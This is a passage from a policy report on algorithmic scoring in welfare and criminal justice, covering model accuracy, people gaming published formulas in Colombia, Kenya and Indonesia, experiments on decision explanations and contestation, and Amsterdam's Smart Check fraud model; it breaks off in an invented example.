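Welfare agencies often hold more varied data than criminal courts, so complex models might have a larger accuracy advantage over simple ones in welfare. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, tested this in southern Bangladesh, where a charity wanted to give cash to the poorest 21 percent of households. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households and compared ways of predicting it.

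| Method | Information used | AUC | Share of the poorest households found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | 45 facts about the household | 0.82 | 52% |
| Random forest | The same 45 facts | 0.80 | 48% |
| Published scorecard | 10 questions | 0.75 | 42% |
| Boosted trees | 1,578 measures of mobile phone use | 0.61 | 32% |
| Random choice | None | 0.50 | 21% |

Given the same facts, the weighted sum was slightly more accurate than the complex model. Asking fewer questions reduced accuracy. In a group of 100 poor households, the scorecard would miss ten that the weighted sum would find. The scorecard's brevity may not explain the whole loss, because its designers fitted it to a national survey from 2016–17, while Aiken and colleagues fitted the weighted sum to local households.

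The phone model was the hardest to explain and much less accurate than the surveys, but it is cheaper because nobody has to visit each household. Aiken and colleagues estimate that it would do the most good for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes, those with small budgets relative to the number of households to screen. The case for an opaque model in those programmes is that it leaves more money for benefits. A family turned away because of its calling pattern would struggle to show that the model was wrong, whereas one turned away by the survey could point out that its roof is not made of cement.

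Fraud detection may be different, but public comparisons of simple and complex fraud models are scarce. Authorities often keep the data secret, and they learn whether someone broke the rules only if they investigate. A model trained on past investigations partly learns whom officials used to suspect, which raises its score when it is tested on the same files. Amsterdam's trial of an explainable fraud model offers some evidence from practice.

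### Text and language models

Simple scores are at the greatest disadvantage when the useful information is in text. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used language models to turn text messages from women's and men's correctional units into inputs for predicting reoffending. Adding these inputs to background facts raised the AUC by 23 percent for women and 29 percent for men. In the best case, the AUC rose 35 percent to 0.72, which implies that the background facts alone had scored only about 0.53 and so predicted very little. Zeng and colleagues also reached 0.72 with eight inputs, although they studied different people and a different period.

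A language model might also help predict reoffending by drawing on what it has read about crime. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this with data on defendants assigned to different judges. The model's predictions added no significant predictive power to the background facts already on file, which predicted little themselves.

Chat models did worse when asked to predict directly. In *AgenticSimLaw* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged 100 cases, and their accuracy ranged from 34 to 71 percent depending on the model and the instructions. The top-scoring models reached 71 percent by predicting that everyone would reoffend, as 71 of the 100 people had. All four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind those of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do.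 A stronger model could make better use of long case notes, but with only a defendant's age and a list of convictions, it would face the same shortage of information that has kept boosted trees and eight-line scores so close in accuracy.

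## Field evidence on people gaming published rules

The accuracy figures for simple and complex models come from the records of people who mostly did not know how a formula would weigh their information. Once an authority publishes the weights, some people may change or misreport their circumstances, and a formula that predicted well on old records may predict poorly on new ones. Governments cite this risk as a reason for secrecy, as the Dutch state did when it defended SyRI.

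### Which facts are worth changing

Imagine a town that pays a $200 heating grant to every family with a poverty score of 50 or less. The score is a weighted sum of three facts, and one family has 53 points:

| Fact | Weight | Family's record | Points | Easiest change | Cost to the family | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large appliances | 5 each | 3 | 15 | Keep one at a neighbour's | $10 | 48 |
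| Rooms | 6 each | 3 | 18 | Knock two into one | $900 | 47 |
| Parent's years of schooling | 2 each | 10 | 20 | Leave out a year | $2 | 51 |

If the family didn't know the weights, it might well lie about schooling, because that costs least, and still miss the grant. A family that knew them would move its fridge next door and come out $190 ahead.

If every family hid one appliance, all the scores would fall by 5, and the town could lower its cutoff to 45 and pay the same families as before. The harm arises because only some families hide things. An honest family with 52 points is poorer than the first one by the town's measure, yet it gets nothing. The harm from publishing a formula therefore depends on how easily people can change the facts that carry large weights, and on how much they differ in their ability or willingness to do it.

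### Colombia's poverty score

In 1994 Colombian municipalities began interviewing households in poorer neighbourhoods and giving each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, under a system called Sisbén. A computer program calculated the score from weighted answers about utilities, housing, education and family members. Urban families scoring 47 or lower qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

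In the early years many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities held unusually many interviews around elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored 47 or just below than just above, and the gap grew until 2003.

Camacho and Conover tested explanations other than manipulation. They applied the same formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody could gain a benefit by lying, and found no jump at 47. That makes the recession of 1999 an unlikely explanation. They also checked the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found that these don't cluster just under the cutoff.

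The evidence points mainly to local politicians and their staff. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had the same score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 percent fell below the cutoff, compared with about half of those in a national survey.

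In most records the score matched the answers, so the cheats had usually altered the answers rather than the scores. To do that reliably, they had to know which answers would produce a passing score. Claimants reportedly cheated too, by hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview, but they could hardly have coordinated 45,000 identical files.

The jump at 47 was larger where the previous mayoral election had been close, but only in the six months before an election. It was somewhat smaller where more people read newspapers or more community organisations kept watch, though that evidence is weaker. Camacho and Conover (2011) describe the jump as corrupt behaviour that coincided with the release of the formula to local officials. In a 2010 draft of the article, they roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should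 have qualified.

This is strong evidence that a known formula can be abused, but the government had given the formula to mayors, who controlled the records and wanted votes. A mayor can alter thousands of files with little effort per file, whereas a claimant has to deceive an interviewer in her home. The study is therefore weak evidence of what claimants would do with a published formula. The effect of releasing the formula is also hard to isolate, because people were learning in those years that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which gave mayors a new reason to lower scores whether or not they had the pamphlet.

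### What secrecy did to claimants

Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and formula in 2003 and kept the formula secret. It also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities and, according to the Inter-American Development Bank, gradually took control of the database away from municipalities. Because these changes overlapped, nobody can tell how much effect the secrecy had. Some claimants still cheated under the new version, according to research from 2008 that Camacho and Conover cite.

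The formula became both secret and harder to guess. *Chosen by a Secret Algorithm*, an account of a 2021 discussion held by CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, explains that in 2016 the planning department switched from scoring what households have to predicting what they could earn. A family can show an official that it has no running water, but it can hardly dispute a prediction of what it could earn without knowing what the prediction was based on. Joan López, a researcher at the Colombian digital rights group Fundación Karisma, said the system was difficult to challenge. The government argued that people who understood the formula would cheat and that this would lead to a macroeconomic crisis.

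Karisma's *Comentarios*, a 2025 response to draft government guidelines on algorithms, objects both to the secrecy of the formula and to people's lack of access to the information the planning department holds about them. The gaming argument is a response only to the first objection. A family already knows how many rooms it has, so showing the family that the database lists five instead of two would let them correct the mistake without revealing how much a room counts.

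The problem also predates the secret formula. In a joint submission to a United Nations investigator, Karisma and the campaign group Privacy International said that people had no adequate means of challenging their classification, and cited a Constitutional Court of Colombia ruling from 2001, two years before the secret formula was introduced. Publishing the weights would not by itself have given anyone a working appeal. These accounts also come from campaigners and don't show how many families the system misclassified. The question is still being investigated. On 3 December, *Sisbén* (Rodríguez Rincón, 2026) described an Amnesty International analysis of why two benefits miss many people who could receive them, and how the algorithm contributes to this.

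Colombia is replacing Sisbén with a universal income registry, the RUI, which began operating on 1 July 2026 (Tulcan 2026, *¿Qué información personal medirá el RUI para clasificar a un ciudadano?*). The registry compares data from 47 public bodies (Trujillo Velásquez 2026, *Hoy empezó en Bogotá la transición del Sisbén al Registro Universal*). The decree published by Función Pública, the civil service department, also lets it use what people declare about themselves. Under the plan described in *¿Recibe dinero por Nequi?* (Sanchez 2026), it will also take account of money that people receive through payment apps such as Nequi.

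A payment record is harder to falsify than an answer in an interview, so the registry weakens the case for a secret formula. But it also brings new mistakes. A transfer may be a loan or a cousin's money, a problem South African applicants had with their distress grant, and a family can't point this out unless it knows which transfer counted. People have had online access to the registry since 1 August, according to El Universal's *Sisbén evoluciona al RUI* (2026). If they can see and correct individual entries there, that would largely address Karisma's second complaint. On the first, Karisma's *Comentarios al proyecto de decreto sobre el RUI* (2024) asked for independent citizens with technical skills to be able to examine the algorithms that classify people.

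### A randomised test in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested what ordinary people do when given a formula, which Colombia's records can't show. The 1,557 participants, all smartphone owners in Nairobi, installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some Kenyan lenders do to decide whom to lend to. In the final weeks, the app offered them up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they had, for example, a high income or a good score on an intelligence test.

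All participants saw the offer, and a randomly chosen group also read the formula in plain words and got a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn. Under one formula, participants earned 200 shillings, minus 1 for every ten texts sent, minus 1 for every ten evening texts, plus 5 for every ten calls made.

The researchers had already measured how easily people change each habit by paying them to change one at a time, for example with 3 shillings for each evening text. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. In the researchers' model, the effort of changing a habit grows with the square of the change. If the rule's weight on a habit earns a person *b* per unit, and a change of *x* units takes effort ½*cx*², where *c* measures how hard the habit is to change, the best choice is *x* =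 *b*/*c*.

The ordinary formula for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimated *c* for texts was 0.035, so the model predicts about 11 fewer texts a week. The formula also added 0.625 cents for each call, but *c* for calls was 0.48, so the model predicts only about one extra call. A formula designed for disclosure accounts for these reactions in advance. The one for income cut the deduction to 0.107 cents a text and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which people find slightly harder to change.

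Participants who knew the weights changed their behaviour in the rewarded direction in about 75 percent of the researchers' estimates, compared with 39 percent for those who had to guess. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but together they affected accuracy. The table gives the typical error in dollars, meaning the gap between what a formula paid people and what it should have paid them, with large gaps counting more heavily:

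| Formula | Weights secret | Weights disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Designed for disclosure | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23 percent. The other formula, when disclosed, had an error 9 percent above that of the secret ordinary formula, recovering 59 percent of the lost accuracy. On the phone records of people with no incentive to change their behavior, however, its error was about 2 percent higher than the ordinary formula's.

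Authorities could take the cruder approach of dropping every input that people can easily change, but Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that this sometimes discards useful information. Another crude option is to retrain the formula each time people adapt to it. After four rounds in the simulations, retraining did about as well as designing the formula for disclosure, but it then got worse.

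The 23 percent figure probably overstates what a benefit office would lose. Björkegren and colleagues chose the traits to predict partly because the two kinds of formula differed on them, and they acknowledge in their appendix that such traits tend to be more sensitive to manipulation. The offer openly invited people to game the formula without penalty, whereas a claimant who misreports her income risks prosecution. Phone habits also explained only about 3 percent of the differences between people in income or intelligence, so paying everyone the same amount would have been nearly as accurate as the secret formula. The result that applies best to other settings is the comparison between inputs, which showed that texts are a bad basis for a published rule. An authority can find that out before it publishes.

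### Lying about a television

An experiment in Indonesia found much less distortion. Like Colombia, Indonesia selects people for benefits with a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income from things officials can observe, such as possessions. *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and Sudarno Sumarto, 2018) examines what happened when the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phones to its poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. In a later survey, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions, but the difference faded, and television sales did not change.

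Some people apparently lied about having a television for a while, but hardly anyone went without one to look poor. The lies reduce accuracy, but an official can check for a television by looking. The experiment varied which questions officials asked but did not test publishing the weights, so it shows that people react to a hint about what counts. Families who knew that a television added 5 points to their score and that they were 3 points over the limit might have reacted more strongly.

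### Age, convictions and attitudes

None of these studies involved defendants or prisoners, but the model suggests that gaming is less of a worry in criminal justice. A 22-year-old man with five arrests can't change his age or erase the arrests, even if he knows how much each factor counts. If he avoids a sixth arrest by committing no more crimes, he has done what the court wanted. Dressel and Farid's formula, based on age and previous convictions, matched COMPAS in accuracy. A court could therefore publish a similar formula and probably lose little accuracy, and defendants would have almost nothing to misreport.

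Inputs from interviews, such as drug use in COMPAS or attitudes in OASys, are easier to manipulate. A prisoner could deny using drugs or feign remorse. But he can guess without seeing the formula that admitting to drug use will not help him, so hiding the weights does little to prevent such answers. A prisoner who takes a job or a course only to improve his score may still benefit from it.

Colombia's experience suggests that officials need watching too. A prosecutor who knew that each extra charge added a point would have a reason to bring more, and a defence lawyer would have a reason to bargain them away. A prison officer who wanted to keep someone in prison could choose the ratings that carry the most weight. Hiding the formula from the prisoner does not prevent this if the staff know it, and the prisoner is the person most likely to object to a false rating.

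The gaming argument is much stronger for scores that select people for fraud checks, because the authority is looking for people already willing to deceive it, and many of the inputs come from forms those people fill in themselves.

### How much a letter gives away

An authority that explains each decision can reveal its secret formula piece by piece. In the invented example, Ms Vega's letter listed how many of her 12 points came from each input. Because she scored on all three inputs, the letter revealed every weight. If it also said that she would have kept her benefit with 9 points, she would know that the cutoff was 10, 11 or 12.

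Formulas that use more facts take more letters to work out. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 315 facts, as many as Rotterdam used, plus a fixed starting value. If each letter gives only the person's facts and total, someone would need at least 316 letters to work out all the weights. No claimant could do that alone, but a political party or a firm selling advice might. People can learn even when they see only the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues recount that a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study which loans a phone-based lender approved, then took $30,000 in a day.

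A letter can be useful without revealing the weights. The city could tell Ms Vega that it had counted late reports in March and June, one change of address and her self-employment, without giving any points. That would tell her enough to produce her receipt for June. It would reveal which facts matter, but not which would be easiest to change for a given effect. She would not know whether the wrong date had decided the outcome, so the city would have to recalculate her score whenever she corrected an entry and tell her the result. Each recalculation would reveal a little more about the weights, but the city could limit this by accepting only corrections that come with proof.

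A letter explaining a decision also arrives after the person has given her answers, whereas a published formula is available before she fills in the first form. Letters are therefore less open to gaming when people face a decision only once, such as a sentence for a past offence. The timing matters less for a benefit that people reapply for every year, because they and their neighbours can learn from last year's letter what to write on the next form.

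## Experiments on what explanations do to people

A letter listing the reports that Ms Vega supposedly filed late helps her only if she notices that the June date is wrong and challenges it. Researchers have tested parts of that process in experiments that randomly assign people to see an explanation or not, or to see different kinds. Any large difference between the groups must come from the explanation. But most of the decisions in these experiments are imaginary, so a participant who misses a mistake loses a few pence at most.

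The results depend heavily on what researchers measure. A claimant can feel fairly treated by a letter she doesn't understand, or understand it perfectly and still miss the error that led to her losing the benefit. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita (2023) objects that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves, and calls for researchers to examine them together with people's right to contest decisions.

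### What claimants think of faster, less accurate decisions

*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) asked people whether they would rather have an official or an AI program handle a benefit claim. The first sample was 987 American adults who matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity. The official would take eight weeks. The program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5 to 30 percent more wrongful refusals. Participants rated all 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely the official) to 100 (definitely the program).

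About half of the participants answered for themselves, and on average they would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. Benefit claimants rated the program 5.9 points lower than other people did. In a British sample of 1,462 people, nearly half of whom received the benefit Universal Credit, participants would accept 5 percentage points more wrongful refusals for each week saved. Claimants there rated the program 5.7 points lower than others did. Even when the program was as fast and accurate as the official, the British ratings averaged 45, slightly in the official's favour.

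The exchange rates are not very reliable, because participants may have read "5 percent more" differently. If officials wrongly refuse 20 valid claims in 100, the phrase could mean 21 wrong refusals or 25. The gap between claimants and other people is more reliable, since both groups saw the same wording.

In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave accuracy about 9 percent less weight than other people did, and gave speed only about half as much weight. These results cast some doubt on the idea that claimants dislike AI because its mistakes would fall on them. Claimants may care about something that the surveys didn't ask about.

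Some of the British participants also read that claimants could appeal to a human official. They believed it, but their ratings changed too little to distinguish from chance. The Max Planck Society's press release, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says that the right of appeal slightly increased trust, which is more than the data support. An appeal may matter more to someone who has lost her rent money than to someone imagining the loss. None of the three studies gave anyone an explanation, so they show how claimants feel about automation but not whether explanations would change their minds.

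Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as the other group would. British non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the program by 4.2 points, although they earned 3 pence for every close guess. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by less than a point. These errors are small on a 100-point scale, but they are a reason for a benefit office to test its letters on claimants rather than on the general public.

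### Feeling fairly treated

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested separately how access to an algorithm and an explanation of its decision affect trust. Participants read about a refused visa application, where the official had little discretion, or about a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official had more. Explanations increased trust more than access did, both in the algorithm and in the official. But the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, which makes it hard to apply the results to other kinds of decisions.

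Fang and colleagues repeated the research in 2025 and again found that explanations increased trust, but they found that access mattered too, according to FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. An authority that wants trust should therefore probably start by explaining decisions in its letters. Civio, however, wanted the source code of Spain's electricity-discount program to find errors, and an experiment on trust can't show whether publishing code helps people find them.

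The style of an explanation seems to matter less than its designers might hope. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles:

- how strongly each fact counted for or against the person;
- how much each fact would have had to differ to change the result, which amounts to a set of counterfactuals;
- a similar past customer and what happened to them;
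- statistics on how people of the same age, sex or occupation had fared.

In the main experiment by Binns and colleagues, 325 British adults judged 12 invented cases in which a computer refused a loan or a promotion, denied a driver the cheapest insurance or froze a bank account. Each person saw only one style of explanation, or none. The style made little difference to whether they thought the process fair or the outcome deserved. It did matter when the researchers showed 65 other people the same applicant turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. People thought worst of the explanation that compared the applicant with a past customer, most consistently when they set it against the counterfactual explanation, which described what would have changed the decision.

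A claimant usually gets one letter, so the main experiment, in which each participant saw only one kind of explanation, is the better guide to how she will react. An official choosing between four drafts is comparing explanations, as the other 65 participants did, and may worry about differences that no claimant will notice.

Interviews with 19 people suggest why the style of explanation had so little effect. Some objected to any judgement based on what other people had done, however the computer explained it. Others accepted a refusal more readily if the explanation named something the applicant could change, such as asking for a smaller loan. Institutions therefore have a reason to choose counterfactual explanations that put responsibility on the applicant, which is close to what Huang and Grote feared.

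*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in the Netherlands that tested explanations of a police algorithm's recommendations to members of the public. The second, with 1,005 participants, added explanations that told people exactly how to get the result they wanted. Every form of explanation increased trust, and the researchers suggest that people may simply appreciate the government's effort. If so, an increase in trust is poor evidence that an explanation is complete or even true.

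An explanation may reassure people even if they don't read it. In experiments on consumers, those who merely believed they could look up how an algorithm worked felt they understood it better, and this feeling could lead them to rely on its results without good reason. A link to an explanation at the bottom of a decision letter might have the same effect.

### Spotting a wrong decision

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has tested whether explanations help people find errors. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being each of five applicants for a credit card. For each one, participants saw the applicant's true details, the lender's decision and a letter about how an algorithm had helped to make it. They then accepted or challenged the decision, and earned money for every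 correct answer.

Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The lender's data showed a debt-collection account that the applicant had never had.
- The algorithm looked only at debt-collection accounts and disregarded everything else, including an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Participants could catch the first mistake by checking the applicant's details. To catch the others, they had to decide for themselves that the algorithm's reasoning was poor.

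The simplest letter listed all the facts available to the algorithm, where each came from and the average for past applicants, but did not identify which ones had affected the decision. A second version listed only the facts that the algorithm had used, how important they were and whether they helped or hurt the application. Another combined the features of both, and the last added the exact rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the letters, including one in which the rule accepts an applicant who has had no debt-collection accounts and no late payments in the past 24 months.

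| Share of participants who | All facts available | Facts used | Combined | Combined, with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew which fact mattered most | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
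| Challenged the refusal based on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that left out relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

People whose letter included the rule felt more confident and were better at naming the decisive fact than people who read the simplest letter, but they were less likely to challenge wrongful refusals. Across the three wrongful refusals, they challenged an average of 61 percent, compared with about 73 percent for readers of the simplest letter. More than 90 percent of every group accepted the correct refusal, so readers of the simplest letter were not just challenging every decision.

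Belton and colleagues suspect that a stated rule leads people to check whether the lender followed it, and distracts them from asking whether the rule makes sense. That seems plausible, though part of the drop may be reasonable. The researchers counted a refusal as wrong if they themselves had predicted the applicant would keep up with payments. A participant who learned that the lender turned down everyone with a recent debt collection might well have thought the lender was entitled to do so.

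Vredenburgh argued that people need to know the rules to recognise unfair ones. This experiment suggests that learning a rule can make a layperson less likely to recognise that it is unfair, at least when nobody suggests what might be wrong with it. In Australia, campaigners told people how Robodebt averaged their income and explained why the method produced false debts. The free experts Vredenburgh proposed would do something similar for claimants, and they now seem more necessary.

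The results are more encouraging for a wrong fact in the file, which more than nine in ten people caught whatever the letter looked like. Real claimants would find this harder, because the participants had the true details in front of them, whereas Ms Vega would have to remember when she filed a report in June or find the receipt. Every group received some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes people would miss without one.

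### From noticing a mistake to correcting it

An appeal takes more than noticing a mistake, and none of these experiments followed anyone through a real one. Belton and colleagues say that little is known about which explanations help consumers contest incorrect decisions.

Research on credit reports gives some idea of what people can achieve when they see their own data. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission arranged for trained helpers to review credit reports with 1,001 consumers. About 26 percent of the consumers identified a potentially serious error, and 21 percent got at least one credit bureau to change a report after a dispute. For about 5 percent, the correction was large enough to move them into a better risk category for borrowing. The study used real credit files, but everyone had a helper and there was no comparison group, so it can't separate the benefit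 of seeing the file from the benefit of the help.

The one-in-twenty rate for credit reports may not carry over to benefit claimants, because credit bureaus collect data from many lenders and sometimes mix up people with similar names, while a benefit office may hold a few facts that the claimant supplied herself. If one claimant in twenty could improve her result in this way, the case for sending people their entries would be strong.

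An authority that judges its letters by satisfaction surveys could easily choose a bad one. The FCA's participants were most likely to call the information sufficient when they had read the letter that led to the fewest challenges. Metikoš and van Domselaar warned of officials who make people feel better about an unjust result, and this letter would have served that purpose well even though everything in it was accurate. An authority could guard against this by copying the FCA's method: putting a wrong date in a sample letter, giving it to paid volunteers who receive the benefit, and counting how many notice the error.

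### Officials who can see how a model works

Several experiments with laypeople suggest that showing officials a model's workings may not help them catch its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some participants also saw the model's weights. In three of the experiments, some participants had a model with two inputs and others had one with eight.

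The experiments included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000. A sensible person would have guessed a price well below that estimate. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's weights corrected the estimate less than people who couldn't, although those with a visible two-input model were the best at predicting the model's estimates. As in the FCA's experiment, people understood the system better but caught fewer of its mistakes.

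In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, people who could see the weights again corrected the model less, unless they had read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the weights probably gave people too much information, so they missed the odd floor plan. They recommend warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate before showing them the model, and hiding the weights until someone wants them.

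Dutch probation officers saw OxRec's score before giving their own view but never saw its weights. These experiments give little reason to think the weights would have helped them assess an unusual offender, though seeing the calculation might have exposed the swapped formula.

The apartment experiments are limited because the participants were laypeople who received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of how accurate their estimates were. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to copy the model's predictions than to adjust them. Showing them the model's weights didn't make them follow its predictions more closely on these apartments.

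In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online workers to use a risk score to predict the behaviour of defendants awaiting trial and of loan applicants. They varied how they presented the score. One version pointed out which facts had raised or lowered it, and another asked people for their own prediction before showing the score. Some versions improved the predictions, but in none of them could people tell how accurate the score was, or rely on it more when it was right than when it was wrong.

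Participants' responses to the score also differed by race. In an earlier experiment on pretrial risk, people were 36.4 percent more likely to go above the score when the defendant was black, and 21.5 percent less likely to go below it. Explaining the score to the defendant would not reveal this bias, because it arises when someone decides how far to depart from the score. In another experiment, on government loans, seeing a risk score made participants more averse to risk and reduced the aid they granted by 8.3 percent.

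Other experiments suggest that explanations can make people more likely to defer to an AI. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. These tasks are very different from benefit decisions, but an official with a heavy caseload has at least as much reason to accept a plausible explanation without checking it.

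Some experiments have found that explanations help. In one with 559 online participants and real pretrial data, counterfactuals and lists of influential facts improved different parts of people's judgement. In another, where algorithms gave decision-makers both right and wrong suggestions, explanations combined with experience helped people detect the wrong ones. This fits Buijsman's view that an explanation helps an official who can use it to check the result. For instance, an experienced caseworker who knows that seasonal workers often report late in June may recognise a bad reason that a layperson would accept.

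### Trials in courts and child protection

Few researchers have tested risk scores on officials making real decisions, and the trials that exist tested the score, not an explanation of it. The best known took place at bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, which rates on six-point scales the risk that a person will miss court or commit a new crime, and also flags a risk of violence. The judge then released the person on a signature or required cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses nearly 1,900 of these cases and finds that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

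A judge who sees scores in some cases may also start to decide the others differently, which would distort the comparison. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated this using the Wisconsin data, the only full set of results from such a trial that its authors could find. In one version, a judge's readiness to follow a score depended on how often she had seen one before. The estimated effect of the score changed with the design of the experiment, and changed a good deal for some groups of defendants. Assigning whole courts to use the score or not would avoid part of this problem, but it would require many courts.

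*Better Together?* (2025) reports a more positive result from a trial in child protection. Staff who handled reports about children could see an algorithm's risk score for some randomly chosen children but not for others. The algorithm predicted whether a child would go into foster care within two years. Harm to children fell when staff had the score, and racial disparities in harm narrowed among children with low scores. So a score can help officials even if they don't come to understand how it works. This supports philosophers such as Durán and Jongsma, who put reliability before explanation, but it doesn't help parents who want to know why they are being investigated.

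We know how judges react to explanations of scores like Wisconsin's only from a very small study. In *"If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?"*, Yaniv Yacoby, Ben Green and colleagues (2022) asked eight sitting American state judges to think aloud while they considered cases with the Public Safety Assessment and counterfactual explanations. The explanations did not change the judges' decisions. At first the judges mistook the counterfactuals for facts about the defendant. Once they understood the counterfactuals, they disregarded them because their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

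A study of eight judges with no comparison group can't establish how courts in general would respond, but their reasoning makes sense. A judge has little use for knowing that a defendant would have scored lower with one fewer missed hearing. But if the court's records wrongly list a hearing as missed, the defendant's lawyer could use the same counterfactual to show that the score should be lower, which would give the judge a correction to consider.

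## Amsterdam's trial of an explainable fraud model

In 2023 Amsterdam screened real benefit applications with a fraud model called Slimme Check, or Smart Check. Staff could see how much each fact had added to a person's score. The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type that had ranked defendants in Kentucky almost as well as opaque models. Amsterdam also tested it for bias, consulted claimants and gave journalists the code, which was much of what critics of earlier systems had asked for. The city nevertheless stopped the trial before the end of the year.

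### What the city wanted to fix

When someone in Amsterdam applies for social assistance, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Missed mistakes also hurt claimants, who have to repay whatever the city overpaid. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as keeping claimants out of debt, rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection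 and save €2.4 million a year.

Smart Check was meant to replace only the caseworker's initial screening of applications. It gave each application a score between 0 and 1 and flagged those above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on the model, an enforcement officer then checked whether a flagged application warranted investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated, and an employee of another department made the decision. Smart Check could therefore lead to an investigation but could not itself refuse anyone a benefit.

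The model used 15 inputs from the population register and the benefit office's files. They covered people's addresses and housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity.

### How an explainable boosting machine works

*InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the method, describes a model that learns a separate function for each input and adds the results. Training starts with the same guess for everyone. The program takes one input, such as the number of addresses on file, and fits a small decision tree to the errors in that guess. It might find that people with four addresses merited investigation more often than the guess implied. It adds a small part of the tree's correction to the guess, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next input. After the last input it returns to the first,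 and it repeats the cycle many times. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) notes that the corrections are so small that the order of the inputs makes little difference.

For each input, the program then adds up all the trees it fitted to that input. Each tree divides people into bands, so the sum is a curve made of flat steps, as *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains. To score someone, the model adds the height of each curve at that person's value to a starting value. It converts the total *t* into a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). Developers can also let the model learn from pairs of inputs, which may improve accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret.

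Here is an invented applicant, Mr Visser, with invented weights:

| Input | His record | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | Same for everyone | −0.20 |
| Addresses on file | 4 | +0.50 |
| Earlier benefit | Yes | +0.20 |
| Savings | €4,000 | +0.15 |
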